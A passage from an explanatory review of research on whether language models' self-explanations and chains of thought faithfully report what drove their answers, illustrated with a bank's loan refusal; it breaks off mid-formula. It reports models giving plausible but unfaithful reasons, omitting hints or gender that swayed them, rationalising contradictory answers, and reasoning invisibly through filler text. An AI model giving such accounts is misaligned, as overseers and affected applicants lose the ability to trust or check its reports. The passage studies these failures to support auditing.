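Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. In 30 samples of written reasoning from a DeepSeek model, the model never tried to predict its own answer, and it often referred to the classifier as some other system that it had no access to. Explicitly telling it to predict its own behavior raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers suggest that training does not reward models for learning how they would behave in a separate conversation. Random variation in the models' answers did not explain the failures,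 at least for Llama 3.3 70B on the income task, where 91% of the failed proposals still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the cause either, since o3 never made a mistake when it had to pick the closest of four inputs.

Later results look better at first. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to edit a text so that their own classification would change. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Across all their tests, each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success.

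The tasks probably explain much of the difference. To make a negative review positive, a model can replace "dull" with "engaging", and almost any reader would then judge the review positive. This requires understanding reviews but hardly any self-knowledge. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how much of the original text remained, but they didn't know the smallest edit that would have worked. A loan decision is closer to the income task, because the applicant needs to know whether the threshold is 38,000 or 45,000 euros, and a model can't work that out from general knowledge of lending.

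Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models name the decisive words before editing. The edits then became smaller in most settings and more closely matched the words people had marked as important, which made the explanations more plausible. The explanations did not become more faithful, because the edits were not consistently better at changing the model's answer.

All the models in these two studies are now at least a generation old, and current ones may be better at predicting their own behavior. According to *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers have trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical questions. The paper itself takes a more direct approach by having a model send the altered question to a separate copy of itself and read the copy's answer.

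A bank can do the same before it sends a letter. It changes the income in the applicant's file to 45,000 euros, changes nothing else, and runs the model several times in new conversations. If the model still rejects the application, the letter is false. If the model approves it, the bank can try 44,000.

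## Reasons a language model writes after its answer

If a letter names an income that would have changed the decision, the bank can check the claim by running its model again with that income. Most explanations from language models are less specific. A typical one would cite the applicant's short credit history and high debts relative to her income, and no single run of the model can disprove that explanation.

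### Where the reasons come from

Suppose the model has read a loan applicant's file and written "refuse", and a bank employee then types "Why?". The software gives the model the file, the word "refuse" and the question, and the model continues the text with likely words. Its training text contained many reasons people give for refusing loans, so it is likely to cite a short credit history, whether or not that affected the decision.

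The explanation may still be true. The same network processed the same file both times, so whatever led to "refuse" may also shape the explanation. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, add that a model could explain itself correctly without any self-knowledge. If it both decides and explains as a human would, its reasons will match its decisions. They won't match when the model decides differently from a person, for instance because of a postcode, which is when an applicant most needs the true reason.

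*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that training chat models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. The models learn from human writing and then from feedback from people, who cannot tell by reading an explanation whether it is faithful.

### Teaching models to give reasons

Researchers were training models on human reasons before today's chat models existed. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed more than 6,000 crowdworkers the correct labels for a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs and had them explain those labels. Each label marks whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts one about an adult walking away empty-handed, and the explanation was "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

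A network trained on this dataset first chose a label and then wrote a reason for it. The researchers read its output for 100 test cases. Among the cases it labeled correctly, only 35% of the reasons were correct. They also tried the reverse order, in which one network wrote the reason and another chose the label from the reason alone. Between 50% and 64% of the reasons were then correct, but label accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

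In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a general text model, with no special architecture, to write its answer and its reason in a single output when the input began with the word "explain". For a film review, it might write "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". They argued that people are black boxes too, and that we rely on people to explain their judgements. People's accounts of their own reasons are not always reliable, though. The researchers evaluated the explanations by asking five raters per example whether the explanation supported the label. A model could score well on this test even if it had ignored the review's comments on the acting when it chose the label.

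Both projects taught models to justify an answer as a person would. Current chat models justify their answers without a dedicated dataset, and often without being asked. Checking whether these reasons are faithful requires a different kind of test.

### Adding a word and looking for it in the explanation

If inserting a word into the input changes the answer, the explanation of the new answer should mention that word. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues built a test on this idea in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) and trained a separate model to find insertions that change the answer.

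In one example, the first sentence describes a musician in a black suit and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" on the grounds that not all men are tall. The editor then changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit." The model sensibly changed its answer to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person," didn't mention the word "blue", which had caused the change.

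The researchers found failures like this on all three datasets, in 37% to 59% of test cases for the worst-scoring model on each. The software tried many insertions in each case and one failure was enough, so these figures do not measure how often explanations are unfaithful. The models were also tiny by current standards. And as Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge, an inserted word may work indirectly, by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text, in which case it is less clear that the explanation should mention the word.

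Another test works in the opposite direction, building a new input from the explanation. A model had answered "neutral" for a pair of sentences and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the same model answered that the first implies the second, so its stated reason did not lead it to its original answer. This happened in 23% to 40% of cases on a dataset about common sense. The test works only where explanations follow a predictable pattern that software can take apart.

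An explanation can pass the insertion test by repeating the whole input, since the inserted word is then bound to be in it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a measure called Phi-CCT that closes this loophole. It is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 20 of 100 insertions in loan files change the decision, and the explanations mention 10 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. That leaves 72 insertions that neither changed the decision nor got a mention, and

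Phi-CCT = (10 × 72 − 8 × 10) / √(20 × 80 × 18 × 82) ≈ 0.42

If the explanations mention all 100 insertions, the score is zero.

Cheah and colleagues used this as a training signal, rewarding a model whenever the two matched. The scores of two models with 8 billion parameters rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on a dataset kept out of training. The researchers also trained models just to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became good at this, but they still struggled to mention the influences they could now detect when asked to explain a decision.

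The training carried over poorly from one kind of insertion to another. A Llama model trained to disclose the influence of random words became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's stated opinion. Training on stated opinions did not improve disclosure of random words, and a Qwen model showed no transfer in either direction. A bank that trained its model to disclose inserted words could not assume that its letters would disclose the effect of a postcode.

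### Removing what the explanation calls decisive

Madsen and colleagues asked models for explanations that software can check. In one version, the model lists the words needed to determine the answer. Software blacks out those words and gives the text back to the model, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. The explanation passes if the model answers "unknown". In a second version, the model blacks out the words itself. In a third, it edits the text so that its answer should change, as in the counterfactual tests of the previous section.

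Their main illustration uses the third version. Llama 2 rejected a CV for a senior software job. When asked for a minimal edit that would change its answer, it replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science, and it then accepted the edited CV. The model has to assess the edited CV in a new conversation, where it cannot see the request for the edit.

Madsen and colleagues ran the checks on five open models and four tasks, and no kind of explanation was reliable across all of them. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral, and blacked-out texts for the larger Falcon model. Llama 2's lists of words did badly on film reviews but well on two other tasks. Rewording the prompts made little difference. The researchers concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general, and saw no reason to trust free-form ones, which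 these checks cannot test. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used the same three checks in research on training models to explain themselves.

For a loan, the test with blacked-out words would be too easy to pass. If the model says that income, debts and credit history decided the case, and software blacks out all three, the model will probably answer "unknown", because no lender could decide without them. The explanation would then pass even if the applicant's postcode had changed the decision.

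The test can also fail because a model falls back on what it learned in training. *From Plausible to Actionable*, the position paper on self-explanations, notes that language models may for this reason keep predicting the sentiment of a text after every emotional word has been removed. Even if the test is to blame, the explanation still named words that the model did not need for its answer.

### Comparing the stated reasons with the causes

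Applicants think in terms of facts such as age or income rather than single words, so Matton, Ness and colleagues tested explanations at that level in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). They asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a few good qualities. Over 100 runs, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited the candidates' traits, skills and ages but never mentioned gender.

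To measure this systematically, the researchers had a second language model list the concepts in each question and write versions in which one concept was different or absent. They collected 50 responses to each version. The causal effect of a concept C on the answer to question x is

CE(x, C) = average over the changed versions x′ of D(P(Y | x′) ‖ P(Y | x))

P(Y | x) is how often the model gives each possible answer Y, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of frequencies are identical and grows as they differ more. The researchers also counted how often the explanations presented each concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between a concept's effect and this count, so a score of 1 means explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

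On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. With so few questions, the margins of error are wide, and GPT-4o's true score on the bias questions could plausibly be between 0.24 and 0.86. The prompts told the models to reason step by step, so their explanations were not purely after the fact.

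In one question, the models had to say which of two volunteers at a bake sale was incompetent, a rich man checking the oven or a low-income man asking for help with measurements. All three models almost always answered that this could not be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help, although his action was just as ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered the caution that developers train into their models, which their explanations did not reveal.

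GPT-4o's explanations left out the effects of such caution more often, and GPT-3.5's left out the effects of social bias more often. GPT-3.5 still scored higher on average faithfulness, so a bank choosing a model by that score could end up with the one whose omissions are illegal.

### What consistency can prove

All of these tests change a text and observe what the model writes. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that the tests therefore measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. A faithful explanation must be consistent with the model's other outputs, but consistency is not enough, because the answer and the explanation may come from different computations inside the network that happen to agree.

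Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the tests gave different results. If they all measured one property, they should have agreed more. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change a language model's output. When an answer changes after an edit, the cause may therefore be the wording rather than the meaning.

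Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to compute how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. It does not edit words to produce a new answer. If "postcode" contributed heavily to the refusal but hardly to the letter explaining it, the score is low. Parcalabescu and Frank present this as a step closer to the model's inner workings, but still call it a consistency measure. An explanation could draw on the same words as the answer and still misstate how the model used them.

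The objection limits what passing a test can prove, but it hardly defends explanations that fail. GPT-3.5's explanations for the nursing job were misleading whatever went on inside the network, because swapping the genders changed the choice. The applicant wants to know which facts in her file led to the refusal and what would have happened if they had been different. Both are questions about the model's behavior, so she does not need a description of the network. Evidence from inside the model could settle more than evidence from its behavior, but a bank that rents its model usually cannot get it.

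### Explanations as an aid to prediction

If researchers can observe a model's behavior, they can ask how much an explanation reveals about it. An explanation has high simulatability if it helps someone predict what the model will do on new inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses this property as a training objective, gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, users can foresee which harmless requests the model will refuse. Convincing explanations do not necessarily have this property. In 2023 research cited by Madsen and colleagues, people found self-explanations very convincing, but how convincing they were did not correlate with how well they helped predict the model's behavior.

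Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got a more favourable result with 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees who leave their jobs, and proceeded as follows:

1. A model reads a description of a person, answers a yes-or-no question and explains its answer.
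2. The researchers pick another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the new case, and predicts what the first model will answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

Since a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can hardly improve, Mayne and colleagues report the share of errors that the explanations removed, which they call normalized simulatability gain:

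NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have removed 9 of 30 percentage points of error, and the NSG is 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors, every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 36.5%). The second cases were real, so the test avoided the odd sentences that random insertions produce. It also did not depend on misleading hints, which newer models fall for less often.

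Learning that a model counted age heavily can often help a predictor do better, even without knowing exactly where the threshold lies. Finding the smallest change that would alter an answer does require knowing the threshold, and models in Mayne's 2025 study rarely found that change for their own answers. Explanations can therefore improve predictions despite that result. For example, an applicant might learn from an explanation that her debts mattered and still not know how much she would have to pay off.

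Some explanations were also much worse than the averages suggest. Mayne and colleagues call between 5% and 15% of them highly misleading, because all five predictors got the new case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The NSG was only 6% on these dilemmas, compared with 43% on predicting diabetes. On the income task, however, education and occupation caused more of the misleading explanations than race and sex did, which suggests that the models mostly had trouble describing a complicated judgement and were not hiding a bias.

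Part of the remaining error comes from randomness, since nobody can fully predict a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. For one Qwen model, Mayne and colleagues estimated that a perfect predictor would reach an NSG of 78%. The model's explanations achieved 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had other causes.

### Whose reasons are they?

An explanation can help with prediction without containing any self-knowledge, for example by reminding the predictor that chest pain matters in heart disease. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the NSG fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, the drop was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained.

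The small difference appeared in every family, even when the other model was stronger, and even for Gemma 3 models, which write no reasoning beforehand to copy from. This is decent evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions. But the explanations were useful mostly because of knowledge of the task, which any capable model has. A language model that had no part in refusing the loan could write the applicant a letter nearly as informative as one from the model that refused it. It would be hard to argue that such a letter describes the procedure "actually applied" to her, as the Court of Justice requires.

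In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models asked to predict the output of text classifiers mostly solved the classification task themselves and changed few predictions because of an explanation. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%. Without explanations or examples, predictors scored above 70% on several datasets because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

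Replacing class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class 0" is supposed to force the predictor to use the explanation. Poché and colleagues tested this with a worthless explanation that only links Class 0 with the concept "surgeon". It beat every genuine concept-based method because it revealed the hidden name. Mayne and colleagues correct for what the predictor can do on its own by subtracting its score without the explanation. An explanation can still raise the score by revealing information about the task, and their swap between model families suggests that this happens often.

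*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared reasons written after the answer with other kinds of explanation. Three small models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. MExGen, the attribution software for language models, produced some of the explanations, which named the sentence or word that had most influenced the answer. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

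| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution result, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

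Reasons written after the answer did much worse than a plain statement of which sentence had mattered. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the attribution results in smoother prose, most of the benefit disappeared. Lenders may be losing information in the same way when they have a language model rewrite attribution scores for customers.

The large gains from reasoning written before the answer should be interpreted with some caution. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, but it also raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. So about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama. In one published example, the second question is about an office, and the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage never mentions that office, which practically gives away the answer.

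The gains of 3 to 4.5 points from after-the-fact reasons overlap with the lower end of the range Mayne and colleagues found, so the two sets of results are closer than they first appear. The tasks also differ. A reason for one answer about a passage may not apply to a different question, whereas a reason for refusing one loan applicant should apply to a nearly identical applicant. The design of Mayne and colleagues is therefore the better guide to loan decisions, although they varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. Neither study used human predictors, and an applicant may learn more or less from a written explanation than a language model does.

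### Using reasons that may be false

*From Plausible to Actionable* proposes judging self-explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act. It calls them "highly plausible, questionably faithful" but potentially very useful. One suggestion is to treat them as arguments. A medical model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. Because the doctor can check every point against the patient's record, it does not matter whether the points describe the model's computation.

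For example, a loan officer could ask a language model to list the reasons for and against a loan. The officer would then compare the list with the file, decide, and write to the applicant with the officer's own reasons. The proposal is convincing for cases like this one, where a person really decides. But the paper acknowledges a risk even here, because people often find a model's reasons persuasive when its answer is wrong.

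The argument that usefulness can replace faithfulness is much less convincing when the model has made the decision. In the paper, self-explanations are also meant to help affected people contest automated decisions, but an argument that a refusal was reasonable does not tell the applicant what caused it. She can use the reason only if it is true, so for her usefulness cannot replace faithfulness. The paper says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that self-explanations alone are not enough for fully automated, high-stakes decisions. It reports no experiment on how often self-explanations would leave people better off.

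A self-explanation can still serve as a first guess for a more reliable method to check. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested this on deciding whether two records refer to the same thing, as lenders do when they match an applicant to a credit file. The models' own explanations were fluent and took little computation, but they were relatively unfaithful. Separate explanation methods were substantially more reliable but needed far more computation. A system called Ellmer used the self-explanations to choose where those methods would search first, which saved time and tokens while preserving the quality of the explanations.

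The bank could run a similar test before it writes to the applicant, by changing the stated reasons in her file and rerunning its model, as it would to check a counterfactual. It should also change facts left out of those reasons, starting with the postcode, because checking only the stated reasons would have missed the effect of gender on the choice of a nurse.

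## Reasoning written before the answer

The bank could also reverse the order and tell its model to work through the application step by step before deciding. The reasoning a language model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Many current models, known as reasoning models, write one without being asked. They learned to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, because long reasoning led to better results.

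A chain of thought has a better claim to be an explanation than a reason written after the decision, because it can affect the decision. Suppose a model reads a loan file x and makes a decision y. If it decides first, it picks y according to the probabilities p(y | x), and nothing it writes later can change y. If it writes a chain of thought c first, it uses p(y | x, c) instead. A statement in c that debt payments take up 45% of the applicant's income can then affect the decision as much as anything in her file.

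A model may be unable to solve a long problem without writing out its reasoning. It does only a limited amount of computation for each word, so it writes down an intermediate result and continues from there, as a person does with a long sum on paper.

But the model can still read the file when it writes its decision, so the applicant's postcode can influence the decision directly, whether or not the reasoning mentions it. The decision may also be settled before the reasoning begins, so that the reasoning only justifies a refusal the model would have given anyway. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting unfaithful reasoning, calls this post-hoc reasoning.

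### The first experiments

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models mention what influences their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In some prompts, they reordered the examples' options so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose that position for the new question. Their chains of thought never mentioned the position and argued in detail for the wrong answers. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

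A bank that puts past decisions into its prompt as examples could create such a bias by accident. If every refused applicant in the examples happened to rent her home, the model might refuse the next applicant because she rents, but write an explanation that cites her debts instead.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the reasoning affects the answer. A chat model with 175 billion parameters generated 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. Most were short, and the average length was four sentences.

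In one experiment, researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for its answer. If the model gives the same answer after half the reasoning as after all of it, the second half did not affect the answer. In another experiment, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. One question said that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly worked out that 7.2% of the people own at least four. When the rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case, the model was clearly using its written reasoning.

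The table gives results for five of the tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the interference changed the answer more often.

| Task | Score for cutting off | Score for mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil-service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
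| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model's answers with full reasoning differed from its answers with none on more than 60% of the algebra problems but less than 10% of the school science questions. The difference was smaller on science because the model could already answer those questions without reasoning.

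A model can also reach a decision on a loan application before writing any reasoning, so lending may be closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studied analytical and common-sense questions, where reasoning often improves accuracy only slightly. Ordinary chat models and reasoning models often used the chain of thought to justify an answer they had already reached. Distilled models, which were trained to imitate the output of a stronger reasoning model, relied heavily on the chain of thought to reach their answers.

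Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer can still be true. An experienced loan officer may see at once that an application will fail and then write down the correct reason. Lanham and colleagues make the same point and add that they had no independent way of knowing how the model really reached its answers. Their experiments show how much the model used its written reasoning, which is only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

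Reliance on reasoning also varied with model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the one with 175 billion did. On addition problems, larger models relied on their reasoning less, and so did models of the same size when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model than the best available. A bank that did so would be giving up accuracy for explanations, much as Rudin's critics say it would with interpretable models.

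### Computation that leaves no text

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the whole chain of thought with rows of dots. If the dots had improved accuracy, the model would have been using the extra computing time for reasoning that nobody could read. The dots did not improve accuracy on any task, which was reassuring at the time.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 13 newer models on two tasks and found that many did become more accurate when given meaningless filler text. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 46% to 57% on one task and from 72% to 82% on the other. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62% to 92% and from 66% to 73%, although limits on how outsiders can use that model may have affected its results. These models can do reasoning that the visible text doesn't show, and they could presumably do so even when that text discusses the applicant's debts.

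Changes in model design may increase this hidden share. The blog post *anthropic has some alignment problems* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI uses a technique called recurrent depth. Such a model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces the next word, so it can do more work per word. The report said this had not been observed to cause problems in practice with OpenAI's Astra model.

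### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin's models were not trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested the same idea on models that were trained to do so. They added a hint to the question, such as a statement that the answer is C, and looked at cases where the model followed it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

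James Chua and Owain Evans got 59% for DeepSeek-R1 in the same year with their own set of hints, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Training models to reason at length therefore seems to make them more likely to mention what influenced them. But R1 scored 39% in the other study, so these rates depend heavily on the hints.

These rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran hint tests on open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The share of reasoning judged to acknowledge the hint was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet was the judge and 82.6% when a combination of keyword rules and a smaller model judged the same reasoning. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Models from every family also acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.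 *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) found that the placement and form of the cue matter too. A bank can therefore learn little about its own model from a published rate, and would have to test the influences it is worried about.

### Ordinary questions

A loan file doesn't normally contain a sentence that gives away the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting such a sentence. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations, where a model contradicts itself if it answers "no" to both.

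For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered "no". When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered "no" again. It answered "no" to the first question 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. Either argument looks reasonable on its own, so a reader would have to compare the two to notice the inconsistency.

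Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs, with ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was one where that leaning led to the wrong answer.

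GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of the pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4% and DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best when it reasoned at length, with two unfaithful pairs (0.04%). Giving it much more room to reason made it slightly worse. It then made up reasons for answers to some questions that it had declined to answer, for lack of information, when it had less room.

The researchers also consider whether different wordings lead a model to recall different facts. It might recall one release date for a film when the question begins with that film and another when it doesn't. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because the models' mistakes consistently favoured the same answer. Some pairs were probably also flagged by chance. When the researchers collected more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates, 76% of the pairs flagged as unfaithful still met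 the conditions.

The 0.04% rate is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out about 75% of the hints it followed, because the two figures have different denominators. The hint tests count only cases in which something improper changed the answer, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues count every pair, and in most pairs the model had nothing to leave out. Their result suggests that this particular bias rarely decides the answer in good reasoning models, but it doesn't show that these models would mention a bias that did.

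A bank can easily adapt this test by asking its model in one conversation whether to grant a loan and in another whether to refuse it. If the model answers "no" both times, neither chain of thought is a reliable account of the applicant's case.

### The argument of Barez and colleagues

Barez and colleagues combine these findings into a general argument against treating a chain of thought as an explanation. It has four premises:

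1. A chain of thought is faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes.
2. Chains of thought often fail these requirements.
3. The failures come at least partly from how language models compute, so better models may not remove them.
4. People rely on chains of thought as explanations anyway, including in fields where mistakes are costly.

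"Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability" concludes that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without checking it by other means. The paper still supports using chains of thought, because they improve answers and give people something to inspect.

The standard in the first premise is stricter than the definition by Jacovi and Goldberg, who ask only whether an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Suppose the model writes that the applicant is a bad risk because people from her street are unreliable, and this is its real reason for refusing her. The step is unsound, so the explanation fails the test of Barez and colleagues. But it is accurate, and no other explanation would be as useful to her in a complaint. An explanation can therefore succeed by accurately reporting bad reasoning, although soundness still matters for deciding whether to trust the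 model.

For the second premise, the hint experiments show that the written reasoning can leave out causes of the answer, and the experiments with shortened reasoning show that the answer can be independent of the text. The evidence for unsound steps is more mixed. Barez and colleagues, citing an early version of a paper by Arcuschin and colleagues, say that models silently correct their own errors, for instance by calculating 16 for one side of a triangle and then using the correct value, 13, in the next step. In the final version, Arcuschin and colleagues found no silent corrections except those that could probably be explained by the models having seen the problems in training. They did find models that used a plainly illogical step to reach the correct answer to a hard mathematics problem and presented the result as a proof. The same models recognised the step as illogical when asked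 about it separately.

The third premise is that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes information in many components at once, while a text presents one step after another. To find the square root of 144, a model might retrieve the fact that 12 × 12 = 144, carry out a procedure and match the question to similar ones from its training, all at the same time. A chain of thought will usually describe only one of these routes. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this comes mainly from smaller models.

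If several routes lead to the same answer, some of the evidence for the second premise is also weaker. A model that still answers 12 after researchers delete the step "12 × 12 = 144" may have used that step when it was there, and switched to another route only because it was gone. Similarly, if two loan officers each have good reason to refuse an application, removing one of them doesn't change the decision.

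For the fourth premise, Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them treat the reasoning as a way to interpret the model. These included 16 of the 42 medical papers, 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems, and one of the four law papers, though four is too few to conclude much from.

The argument supports its modest conclusion. Even a low rate of unfaithful reasoning would justify checking, because the applicant can't tell whether hers is one of the bad cases. The argument gives less support to the paper's title, because a text that describes only one of several routes to a decision is incomplete but may still be true.

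### Leaving something out

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) use that distinction to argue that the hint tests count incompleteness as unfaithfulness. Any short text about a large parallel computation has to omit some of it, so an omitted hint doesn't prove that the rest of the text is false.

The paper first reproduced the usual result with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three kinds of hint. One attributed an answer, such as B, to a Stanford professor. Another put the answer in the prompt's metadata, and the third marked it with black squares. When a hint changed a model's answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint.

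Zaman and Srivastava then applied other tests to the chains that had failed. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for the smallest model with the professor hint, and mostly in less than 20% for the other two models. So some of the reasoning mattered, but most answers would have been the same without it. Another test made the model unlearn individual steps. For the smallest model, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way contained a step that affected the answer. This standard is generous, because one influential step is enough for a whole chain to pass.

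Zaman and Srivastava also generated up to 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains of thought mentions the hint. For the professor hint, this chance came close to 90% for one model with k = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two. They take the increase with k as a sign of incompleteness, since a truly unfaithful model would not mention the hint however many responses it generated.

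This is their weakest argument. If a model mentions the professor in only 13% of its chains, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

Any occasional behaviour is likely to appear at least once over enough attempts. The applicant gets only one explanation, so the relevant rate for her is the one for a single attempt. Even 16 attempts made little difference for the metadata and the black squares.

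Their best evidence comes from separating two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question without the hint and x_h the question with it, and let c and c_h be the chains of thought that the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

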